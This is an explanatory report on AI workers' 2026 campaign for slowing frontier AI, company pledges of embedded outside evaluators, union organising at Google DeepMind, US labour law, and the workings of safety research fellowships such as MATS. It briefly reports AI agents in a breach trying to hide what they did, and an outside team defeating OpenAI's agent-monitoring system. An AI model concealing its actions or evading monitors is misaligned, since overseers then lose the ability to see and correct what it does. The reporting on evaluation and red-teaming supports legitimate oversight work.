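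A day later, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman told reporters in Congress that the petition was "very important" and that OpenAI had helped draft its language. Astral Codex Ten had already mentioned a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the petition and had let non-profits act as figureheads, and gave it perhaps a 30 per cent chance. Altman's remark supports part of this theory, because a company that helps with the wording has some influence over what its staff request. It does not show that OpenAI started the petition or that employees signed reluctantly.

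The statement was therefore not much of a protest against management, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei had not signed when the list first appeared, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that he may have waited to avoid pressuring his employees. After he signed, employees who added their names risked little because they were agreeing with their boss. Signing took more courage at Meta. On the same day, Zuckerberg told The New York Times that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The 62 Meta employees who signed were publicly disagreeing with him, although some were senior and some withheld their names.

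A reader of Mowshowitz's blog objected that employee letters work when they put pressure on managers, as the OpenAI letter did in 2023, whereas the 2026 call sought to change government policy. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are useful because they help officials justify acting. Although executives' signatures weaken a letter as a protest, they make it more persuasive to a government, which might ignore engineers whose employer disagreed with them.

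### Did signing cost anything?

Critics thought the executives were asking the government to do something they could do themselves. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. Others suspected established companies of seeking rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down.

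The signers had already answered Sinofsky in their statement by pointing to competition. Astral Codex Ten, which supported them, estimated that removing any single company would slow the field by less than 10 per cent. That company's researchers would work elsewhere and cloud providers would find other customers, while the most cautious company would lose its influence. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether the world would ever need to slow AI down, but thought it would be "negligent" not to have a plan for doing so.

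This is a good reply to the demand that one company stop alone. But a company has several options between endorsing a statement and stopping. It could publicly promise to slow down if its competitors did, or assign staff to work out how a joint slowdown would operate. Michael Trazzi, an activist, had led marches to the headquarters of AI companies to demand such a promise. Neither endorsement in July included a commitment of either kind.

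That month, OpenAI joined other companies in backing a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This was also hard to reconcile with pacing, because a government could order a company to stop offering a model on its own servers but would have no practical way to recall downloaded copies. Anthropic did not sign the letter.

Companies do have a legal reason for caution. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law, and two people told the New York Times that the AI companies feared an antitrust case if they agreed to a slowdown among themselves. That risk also gives them a legitimate reason to involve the government.

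Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement too timid. He compared the signers to engineers who believed that a bridge might collapse but began by saying how much it could improve commutes. He wanted them to say plainly that the world might need the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that far fewer people would have signed a statement containing the word "stop". The wording attracted many signers, but their employers could satisfy it by doing very little.

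### Coxon's resignation and the September pledges

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees who signed in July, resigned publicly on 8 September. He told the New York Times that the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents had made him more afraid that companies could not keep control of such rapidly improving models, but he described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing".

The same day, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote on Friday that he was worried AI would "kill us all". All three are on the July list. The statement had shown them that hundreds of colleagues shared some version of their concern and that their employers would tolerate them saying so, though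 it had not committed them to anything. Coxon's example probably encouraged them to say much more than the statement had.

AI workers also urged top executives to pause development to allow more time to make it safe, according to the New York Times report in The Irish Times. This demand was stronger than the one in July, and it was addressed to the people who could grant it. Altman told an employee meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. This was close to what Trazzi's marchers had asked for, although Altman said it to his staff and did not specify what would trigger a slowdown.

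On 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Alongside the essay, Anthropic committed to bring in embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access. It could do this without other companies. Altman agreed with the essay and pledged the same day that OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators too. Musk also agreed, and Hassabis backed the effort.

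### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic kept the main part of its promise within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

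Publication rights were harder to settle. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

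Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic planned three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- Those in the third have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

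SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, began in the first tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and in early talks with Hugging Face.

On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two other parts of the August report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on the automation of research and development. The reviews show that METR can publish assessments of Anthropic, but not how much the new access contributes, since METR had reviewed the company's risk reports before it received that access. A finding that Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet would be better evidence. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, which some experts consider a threat to the evaluators' independence.

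OpenAI took longer and promised less access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for the first phase of its programme. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement "does not meet Altman's commitment" to employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to something closer to what Altman pledged.

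OpenAI had already shown that it could let outsiders look closely at its systems. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, which METR published on 22 October. In between, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then publicly urged it to keep its promise on evaluators. A three-week project is useful but differs from continuing access, because the company can decide what to open up and when.

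Altman's other offer, to slow down alongside rivals, is harder to check because he set no date or condition. He and Amodei could each say they are still waiting for the other companies or the government.

### The government's response

The American government did not clearly accept or refuse the request. President Trump's administration had argued that international rules for AI would disadvantage the United States against China, although, according to The Next Web, this stance might be softening. The administration was already intervening in the release of particular models. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. By the end of July, the White House had also sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing frontier models.

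The White House Accord of September encourages outside checks but contains no agreed way to slow development. Reuters reported that the United States and China also agreed to an AI dialogue after a summit late that month. International talks are closer to what the signers wanted, but the petition can hardly have caused them, because Hashim had written in July that American and Chinese officials expected to start talking about AI in September. The petition might have influenced what the two governments discussed, although neither has said so.

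Some members of Congress were more receptive. Representative Ted Lieu linked the July statement to a proposed "kill switch" bill for AI. After Coxon resigned, Representative Ro Khanna called the outpouring from AI workers a "wake-up call" and proposed a new regulatory agency. Like the whistleblower bill, both proposals are some way from becoming law.

### Did staff pressure make the difference?

The breach, commercial interest, fear of regulation and staff pressure gave the companies reasons to support pacing in 2026. The order of events helps distinguish between these reasons, at least for the earlier decisions. On 4 June, seven weeks before the petition appeared, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause AI development. Its endorsement in July was therefore not a concession to employees. OpenAI's pause in training directly followed the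 breach, and Altman was already describing it on the day the statement appeared.

The breach probably affected the number of signatures more than the text, which covered automated research, the subject of Anthropic's warning in June, and did not mention hacking. However, one OpenAI signer commented that recent events had shown the need for more work on making models behave as intended. The breach had also brought employees of three companies together to discuss what to do.

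The evidence that staff pressure mattered is stronger for September. The companies could have promised embedded evaluators in July or August if the breach alone had prompted them to. Amodei made the promise four days after Coxon resigned, while employees were asking executives for a pause, and Altman followed within hours. This timing is not conclusive, because Amodei may have been working on his 3,800-word essay before Coxon left, and the investigation of the breach had only recently revealed how the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Coxon's resignation had also alarmed Congress, so fear of new laws gave executives as much reason to respond as fear of losing staff.

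Employees wanted more time, but the companies agreed to evaluators, which fit their commercial interests better. According to Reuters, the companies present evaluators as a way to keep advancing AI safely without slowing it down. A pause could have reduced the value of the shares both companies were preparing to sell, whereas a respected outside assessor might reassure investors. An international system could also suit them better than a government that restricts one model at a time. Commercial interest does not explain everything, though, because Anthropic gave METR more freedom to publish than it first wanted to give.

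Fear of regulation, or at least a wish to satisfy the White House, seems to explain more of OpenAI's behaviour. The company cited the accord when it announced its evaluators, and it offered less access than Altman had promised before the accord. Anthropic cited both the accord and its own earlier commitment.

Anthropic, where nearly 10 per cent of employees signed, gave the most access, while OpenAI, where about 3 per cent signed, gave less. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern. Anthropic has also long attracted people who worry about AI safety, including its executives, and that culture could have led to both the signatures and the access.

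Staff pressure therefore probably led executives to make the September pledges sooner and to speak more frankly, but there is little sign that it slowed the development of any model. Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. In the dispute over political spending at OpenAI, Lovely had internal Slack messages and could show that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the company's statement for employees on the day it came out. No comparable record has emerged of how Amodei or Altman decided what to promise in September.

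## Can AI workers use unions and strikes to press for safety?

A trade union lets employees negotiate with their employer as a group, and organise a strike if negotiation fails. Staff at Google DeepMind in London hope to win the first recognised union at a frontier AI company, while some American campaigners want researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic to organise less formally. In both Britain and the United States, the law helps employees much more when their demands concern their own jobs than when they object to what an AI system might do to other people.

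### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Organising at Google's British offices began with ordinary workplace complaints. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and worries about pay and grievance procedures. Unite ran the campaign with the Communication Workers Union (CWU), and the two submitted an application concerning Google to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that decides disputes over union recognition. The committee published its papers on the case in November 2025. Google still had no recognised union in Britain in May 2026.

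The drive at DeepMind had a different cause. It started in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In April or early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The announcement gave neither the turnout nor the number of members, so the result doesn't show that most of DeepMind's London staff wanted a union. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was true of the staff as a whole.

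On 5 May the unions asked Google to recognise them. The employees behind the request had four demands, according to Computer Weekly:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military;
- the return of the promise on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for each employee to refuse to work on a project for moral reasons.

These demands come from the ethics tradition, but someone who feared a loss of control could use the last two just as well.

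Staff also discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. A developer told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that managers had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each and given "non-answers" at staff meetings. A research strike would leave existing products running but slow the development of their successors. That would put pressure on Google where it competes with other frontier companies and reduce capabilities work, as many safety campaigners already want.

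Google refused to recognise the unions on 19 May but offered to meet them through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service. The talks failed. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that Google had left the talks to personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a Wired report. Google replied that it had "acted in good faith from the outset".

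On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. They have requested a ballot, but the committee does not appear to have granted one by early December. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) wrote on 1 December that staff would vote "soon", as the organisers also expect, and that the union would represent 1,200 people. Wired put the number at about 1,000, and the CWU at "over 1,000". The exact number cannot be known until the parties or the committee define the group.

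### How a British union wins recognition

An employer can recognise a union voluntarily at any time. If it refuses, the union can use a legal procedure called statutory recognition:

1. The union writes to the employer, which has 10 working days to respond. If the employer offers to negotiate, as Google did, the two sides have another 20 working days for talks, and Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) notes that they can agree to extend this.
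2. If the talks fail, the union applies to the Central Arbitration Committee. It must already have enough members in the "bargaining unit", the group of workers it wants to represent.
3. The committee decides whether to accept the application. It accepts most of them, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).
4. The union and the employer try to agree on the bargaining unit. If they cannot, the committee decides.
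5. The committee holds a ballot unless most workers in the unit are union members. *Ballot on union recognition*, a government guide, explains that it may hold one even then, for example if many members seem not to want the union to represent them.
6. The union wins if more people vote for it than against it.

The membership requirement in the second step is 10 per cent of the unit, or about 100 people at DeepMind. Community, another British union, states in *Changes to trade union recognition thresholds welcomed* that the requirement has already fallen to 2 per cent. However, the law firm A&O Shearman describes 2 per cent as the lowest figure ministers could set in future regulations. Thompsons, whose lawyers act for unions, also treats the reduction as a power the government has yet to use in its *Trade Union Recognition*.

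The voting rule changed on 6 April 2026, a month before the DeepMind request. A union used to need a majority of votes cast and the support of at least 40 per cent of the whole unit. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* confirms that it now needs only the majority. If the DeepMind unit had 1,200 people and half of them voted, the union would need 301 votes to win, instead of 480 under the old rule. Unions also no longer have to show before the ballot that most of the unit would probably support them.

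In a summer 2026 case involving security and reception staff in London, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) came 29 days after the application. At that pace, the DeepMind unions would learn around 11 December whether they had completed the third step, so a vote before the new year looks unlikely.

### What Google would have to negotiate

Winning the ballot would not oblige Google to negotiate over military contracts. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Part I Guide for the Parties* (2017) explains that statutory recognition gives a union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions' formal request to Google covered only those subjects. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management has made the same point to staff, and management is right about the law. Google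 could choose to discuss ethics with or without a recognised union. Even on pay, the law would require it to negotiate but not to reach an agreement.

The staff would therefore have to win their main demands through pressure. A British union can call a strike without being recognised, but its members must approve it in a separate ballot. The strike must also be part of a "trade dispute", meaning one mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or staff duties. If it is not, the employer can ask a court to stop it.

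The courts considered a similar case in 1977, when BBC technicians planned to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal stopped them because their dispute was not about their jobs. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the result might have been different if they had asked for a contract that let them refuse such work. Later judges warned that a union cannot turn every political dispute into a trade dispute by requesting a new clause. Still, a right of moral refusal would change what DeepMind employees have to do at work, so a strike for that right would be easier to defend in court than a strike to end Google's contracts with Israel.

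Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who took part in the union drive, lost patience with petitions and resigned in October 2026. "We should have gone on strike this year," she told The Intercept, as quoted in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She had worked on electricity grids, not military projects. On leaving, she published a DeepMind contract that barred researchers for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that the company now wants to amend these contracts, though her article relies on Liguori and two anonymous union supporters. If they are right, Liguori's resignation did more for employees' freedom to speak within a few weeks than months of Acas talks.

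### Protected concerted activity in the United States

American employees have some protection even without a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars most private employers from punishing employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection". Lawyers call such action "protected concerted activity".

The Act covers well-paid professionals, including ordinary research scientists, but not independent contractors or supervisors. Anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or direct other employees is a supervisor, whatever their job title. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947, after foremen in car factories began to unionise, because it thought employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who managed staff for them. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who shape company policy. As a result, the researchers a company most fears losing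 often have the least legal protection. For example, a researcher at an AI company who decides what six colleagues work on might count as a supervisor, and the company could then dismiss her for signing a letter that her team could sign safely.

"Concerted" means that at least two employees act together, or that one speaks for others. Their aim must also relate to their interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this can include political advocacy, such as the minimum wage and union rights advocacy in that case, but not if the connection to employment is too weak.

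Whether the National Labor Relations Act protects a safety complaint can depend on whose conditions it concerns, as two cases about temperature show. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven machinists walked out of a bitterly cold workshop in January. The Supreme Court ruled that the company could not dismiss them, even though they had no union. In *The Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), nurses told a state hotline that a nursing home was dangerously hot. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, found that their complaint was unprotected because they had acted for the residents rather than over their own working conditions.

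Suppose an AI company halves the team that tests its models. Five researchers, none of them a supervisor, write to management together to ask for more staff and fairer performance reviews. They say they now work every weekend and that colleagues who report bad results get poor reviews. This letter qualifies because workload and discipline are working conditions, even if the five care mainly about preventing a catastrophe.

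Now suppose that the same five have plenty of staff and fair reviews, but refuse to work until the company delays a model that they think could help terrorists design a pathogen. The danger falls on the public, so the refusal probably does not qualify for legal protection and the company could dismiss them for it. If they had also reported the danger to an authority, whistleblower law might protect them for the report, but not for the strike.

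Legal protection depends on a protest's form as well as its aim. Employees who refuse some of their tasks while drawing their normal pay generally lose protection, because American law treats this as a partial strike. A research strike on Gemini by Google staff in California would probably be unprotected for that reason, even if it were about pay. In 1939, the Supreme Court also refused to protect workers who had occupied their employer's buildings. After the 2024 sit-ins over Google's Israeli cloud contract, workers complained to the Board that the company had dismissed or suspended about 50 people in retaliation, and some said they had never entered the offices. HR NEWS found no public report of an outcome.

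### Scott Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that safety-minded staff at AI companies should form informal groups. He does not expect them to seek official recognition. He writes that two employees who put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough, and that those who dislike the word "union" could call themselves a research council. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is already helping interested people.

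Alexander thinks such groups could demand whistleblower protections, larger safety teams and figures on how much computing power those teams receive. They could also set deadlines for companies to keep the promises they made in September about embedded evaluators. He argues that even employees who trust their managers have a reason to organise. Executives struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside the company can enforce them, and a group that would protest publicly if a promise were broken makes that promise more credible.

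His account of the law is mostly sound, although he makes legal protection sound easier to get than it is. Two people are enough for concerted activity, but they still need a work-related aim and must not be supervisors. He suggests campaigning against recursive self-improvement on the ground that it would automate researchers' jobs. A demand for notice or severance pay before that happens would fit the Act well, much better than a demand that nobody build self-improving systems. He acknowledges that the end of the world does not count as a working condition, since it would damage everything else just as much.

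He is also right that employees can strike over issues unrelated to their own working conditions if they accept the risk of dismissal. He considers this risk small, partly because firing top researchers would be a public relations disaster. That may be true of a famous scientist, but a junior engineer on a work visa could have to leave the country if dismissed.

### Could unions agree to limits that companies cannot?

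Alexander's most ambitious idea is a deal between unions at rival companies. He imagines OpenAI telling its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic might build one first. The OpenAI union asks the Anthropic union whether it would strike over such a project. If it would, both unions can refuse the work, and neither company has to worry that the other will get ahead. Antitrust law makes it risky for the two companies to agree on this themselves, but Alexander writes that negotiations between unions get less scrutiny.

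Congress created an antitrust exemption for unions in 1914, and in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) the Supreme Court held that it applies as long as a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. The exemption would probably cover two unions that each threatened to strike over the automation of their members' jobs.

The looped transformer deal is more doubtful because its purpose is to keep a dangerous product from being built, and a court might see little connection between that and the workers' interests as workers. Any involvement by executives would add to the legal risk. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court held that a union loses its exemption when it agrees with one set of employers to impose terms on others. If Altman encouraged OpenAI's researchers to call their friends at Anthropic, a court could treat the unions as go-betweens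 in an illegal agreement between the companies.

Alexander concedes that his example may be borderline legal, and that much would depend on whether it looked like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the chief executives. But he also recommends organising to give well-intentioned companies more options when "executives' hands are tied". The more a union serves that purpose, the weaker its claim to the exemption. He expects any penalties to be light, but antitrust law lets injured businesses sue for three times their losses. No court appears to have ruled on an agreement of this kind between AI workers.

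Labour law also limits what unions can do. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that federal judges could not order them back to work while the dispute went to arbitration. But in a separate case it held that their union had run an illegal secondary boycott, putting pressure on one business to stop it from dealing with another. A union at a cloud company that struck to cut off a reckless AI developer could face the same charge.

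### Who opposes a union

In November 2026 Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, speak to its British employees about joining (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, and Google said it signed to comply with the new employment law. Access lets Prospect recruit but does not oblige Google to negotiate. At DeepMind, the company prefers what it calls "constructive and direct dialogue" with employees, and organisers told Steinhorn that managers had at first argued that unions were undemocratic.

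Google also says it has listened to employees who oppose a union, but few of them have explained their reasons publicly. The questions Unite answers for Google staff suggest some of their doubts, including whether everyone in a role would get the same pay, whether they would lose money in a strike or become unpopular, and whether they could still take a problem directly to their manager. These worries are natural in a well-paid workforce with little experience of unions. Only 3.7 per cent of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, according to official figures cited by Steinhorn.

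Others at DeepMind disagree with the campaign's aims. Liguori told The Intercept that many of her colleagues accept that the West must defend itself against Russia and China, and that opposition to all military work is much less common than opposition to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An employee could want a union for better pay and still vote against one that promised to fight Google's defence contracts. Under the old 40 per cent rule, opponents could often defeat a union by not voting, but now they have to vote against it.

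## How do AI safety research fellowships work?

Fellows in AI safety research usually spend several months on a project under a mentor. Non-profits run most of these programmes, and Anthropic and OpenAI have started their own. Applications have grown much faster than places, largely because few people can supervise this research and they also have their own work to do.

### From first course to fellowship

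Many newcomers begin with a free online course from BlueDot Impact, where they read about AI risk and discuss it in small groups. The course gives them an overview of the field but little research practice.

People who want to do technical work may then need engineering skills. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches these skills in four or five weeks at a shared office for AI safety organisations in London. Participants program in pairs. After an optional week on neural networks, they spend a week each on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning and model evaluations, and a final week on a project.

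For its summer 2026 course, ARENA received 571 applications and selected 35 people, about 6 per cent, after a coding test and interviews. (Its report also gives the number of offers as 30.) Twenty-seven people started the course and 26 finished. Participants estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken almost ten weeks. One thought the course had hardly sped up the learning but had provided "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

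People who cannot yet leave a job or degree can try research part-time. SPAR and AI Safety Camp organise projects that small teams carry out online over a few months.

LASR Labs and Pivotal run full-time fellowships from the same London office as ARENA, and ERA runs one in Cambridge. LASR's fellows spend a preliminary week comparing possible projects, because beginners find it hard to tell which are promising. MATS runs its fellowship mainly from Berkeley, California, and London. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. It has one stream for experimental work and another for strategy and governance, according to bruce's forum announcement, *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd*. Anthropic began its fellowship in early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot in April 2026.

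The table gives the most recent terms that these programmes have advertised.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | None | Housing, food and travel |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £11,000 in total | Food, office and travel |
| MATS | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months | $6,400 a month | Housing, meals, travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing |
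| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month for computing, for experimental work |
| Anthropic | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month for computing |
| OpenAI | Nearly 5 months | A monthly stipend | Computing support and credits for using its models |

Anthropic pays its fellows almost $16,700 a month, twice as much as Astra and 2.6 times as much as MATS, although MATS also houses and feeds its fellows. A software engineer with a family might afford to join Anthropic's programme but not the others.

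Few people take every step in order. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer course had come from AI safety work or another fellowship and wanted stronger engineering skills. MATS accepts people with no experience in AI safety, and an applicant who has already published good research has little reason to take an introductory course first. Someone rejected by MATS may find ARENA useful preparation for reapplying.

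### How MATS finds mentors

MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. It described the process after its winter 2023–24 programme. Researchers offered their time through a form, and MATS's leaders considered how far each person's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and how much experience the person had. They also considered how much difference MATS would make. A professor with plenty of good doctoral students, for example, would gain less from the programme than an independent researcher with none.

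A mentor's value also depends on who else is mentoring. If ten mentors are already studying the same approach, an eleventh adds less than someone with a different idea, especially if the approach turns out to be a dead end. MATS was conscious of its influence on the field's mix of research, since it was training a cohort of about 60 people when it estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. Interpretability accounted for 52 per cent of that cohort's final presentations, and MATS planned to reduce that share. By autumn 2026 the programme had seven tracks, including theory, policy, security and biosecurity, and one for people who want to found organisations.

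### How MATS chooses fellows

In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors set their own questions and tasks for applicants. The programme admitted 63 of 429 applicants (15 per cent), but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent. Some applicants also took a general programming test. Among those accepted, 40 per cent had a perfect score, compared with 15 per cent of applicants, though mentors rejected some people with perfect scores. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, put 30 applicants through about a month of remote training, ending with a research project in pairs, and then kept 10.

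This was a lot of work for mentors and became harder as applications increased. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis written to help improve the selection process, describes the central review that MATS introduced for summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then graded the remaining applications. About 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

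Applicants for experimental research received a combined score:

Score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

R stands for research skills, T for technical skills and S for soft skills. T was 50 per cent machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent software engineering and 20 per cent mathematics. Before adding up the total, MATS multiplied R by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the research they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

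Suppose two applicants both earn 80 out of 100 on every criterion, but one has studied language models and the other particle physics. If MATS classes the physicist's experience as distant, the physicist scores 64 and the other applicant 80. Even with full marks for technical and soft skills, the physicist would reach only 74. MATS advertises for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook", but this formula makes it harder for them to get in. Relevant experience may well predict success in a short fellowship, which leaves little time to learn a new field.

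For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS asks applicants to write two long answers and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who advance in the experimental track take one or two further assessments, which test technical ability and "research taste" (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing). The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Mentors then interview the applicants who interest them, often set their own tests, and rank the applicants. Applicants also rank the mentors, and MATS uses both rankings to match them.

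MATS may disqualify applicants who use a language model to write any part of their application without permission, though in summer 2026 it used language models to grade applications. This difference is reasonable because MATS wants to know how well applicants can think. But automated grading of written answers may favour people who know which answers the models score highly.

### The twelve weeks and the extension

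Fellows spend the early weeks settling on a project. How much choice they have depends on the mentor. MATS's *Autumn 2026* includes a cybersecurity mentor who assigns the direction but lets fellows decide how to pursue it, and a biosecurity mentor who welcomes fellows' own ideas but warns, "I will not debug code." Anthropic's mentors present their ideas to fellows at the start. Fellows have about a week to try some out and state their preferences, then receive a project in the second week.

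After that, fellows work full-time on their research and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who keeps track of the project and helps when it stalls. About halfway through, fellows usually submit a written plan explaining which danger they are trying to reduce and how the project would help. There are seminars, informal talks and social events, and most fellows share housing as well as an office. In the final week, they present their results to other researchers.

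MATS has dropped or changed parts of this programme that fellows disliked. In winter 2023–24 it held seven weekly discussions of AI strategy, which fellows attended unless they opted out. More than half wanted fewer discussions, and some found it hard to spare half a day near deadlines. MATS decided to make later discussions voluntary.

Most fellows apply to stay on because twelve weeks is a short time to learn a subject and finish a paper. In winter 2023–24, 36 of the 50 applicants had secured an extension by the time MATS wrote its report, and the extension lasted less than four months. MATS considered whether applicants had found their own funding, which gave it an outside opinion of their work but could leave a good researcher without support. It now pays for extensions of 6 to 12 months and accepts about 80 per cent of applicants, based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind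 review of the fellow's written work.

About three-quarters of fellows continue into the extension, so for most the programme lasts at least nine months. The extension makes up roughly 60 per cent of all the time fellows spend at MATS. Fellows have more independence then, and are expected to turn a promising project into a publication and find their next job.

### What a place costs

While raising money for the 2026 programmes, Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, said each additional fellow would cost $40,800. In summer 2026, a fellow received a $15,000 stipend from MATS and a $12,000 computing budget, which would leave $13,800 for housing, food, travel and staff.

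That figure already looks too low. The winter 2027 programme offers a stipend of $19,200 and at least $24,000 for computing, which comes to at least $43,200 before housing and travel. The actual cost may be lower if many fellows do not use their whole computing budget. The extension adds $46,000 to $92,000 in stipends alone, at $7,680 a month.

Stipends have both risen and fallen. MATS cut its rate from $40 an hour to $30 for winter 2023–24 after surveying former scholars, 35 per cent of whom said they would have taken part without pay. The saving paid for about 18 more scholars. MATS acknowledged that the survey excluded anyone who had turned down a place because of the pay. It also heard of one person who had decided not to apply because of the lower rate.

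Fellowships also take up mentors' time, which Kidd's figure does not appear to include. When MATS asked mentors what they would otherwise have done that winter, 74 per cent said they would have spent more time on their existing projects. Mentors get some of this time back when fellows help with their research, but a fellow who needs a lot of supervision may slow a mentor down.

### Why mentors limit growth

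The number of places in a fellowship is the number of mentors multiplied by the average number of fellows each one takes:

places = mentors × fellows per mentor

The number of places in a fellowship is the number of mentors multiplied by the average number of fellows each takes, so attracting more applicants does not add places. If MATS has 100 mentors who take an average of 1.2 fellows each, it has 120 places and can accept 5.5 per cent of 2,200 applicants. If advertising doubles the number of applicants, MATS still has 120 places and accepts 2.7 per cent. If it instead recruits 10 more mentors who take the same average number of fellows, it gains 12 places.

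MATS's growth since winter 2023–24 fits this pattern.

| | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 429 | About 2,200 |
| Mentors | 23 | About 100 |
| Places | 63 | About 120 |
| Fellows per mentor | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 15% | 5.5% |

The older report gives the number of mentors as 20 in its summary but 23 in its main text, which also names them. Applications grew fivefold, while places nearly doubled. In 2026, MATS added an autumn cohort to its summer and winter ones, according to its call for applications.

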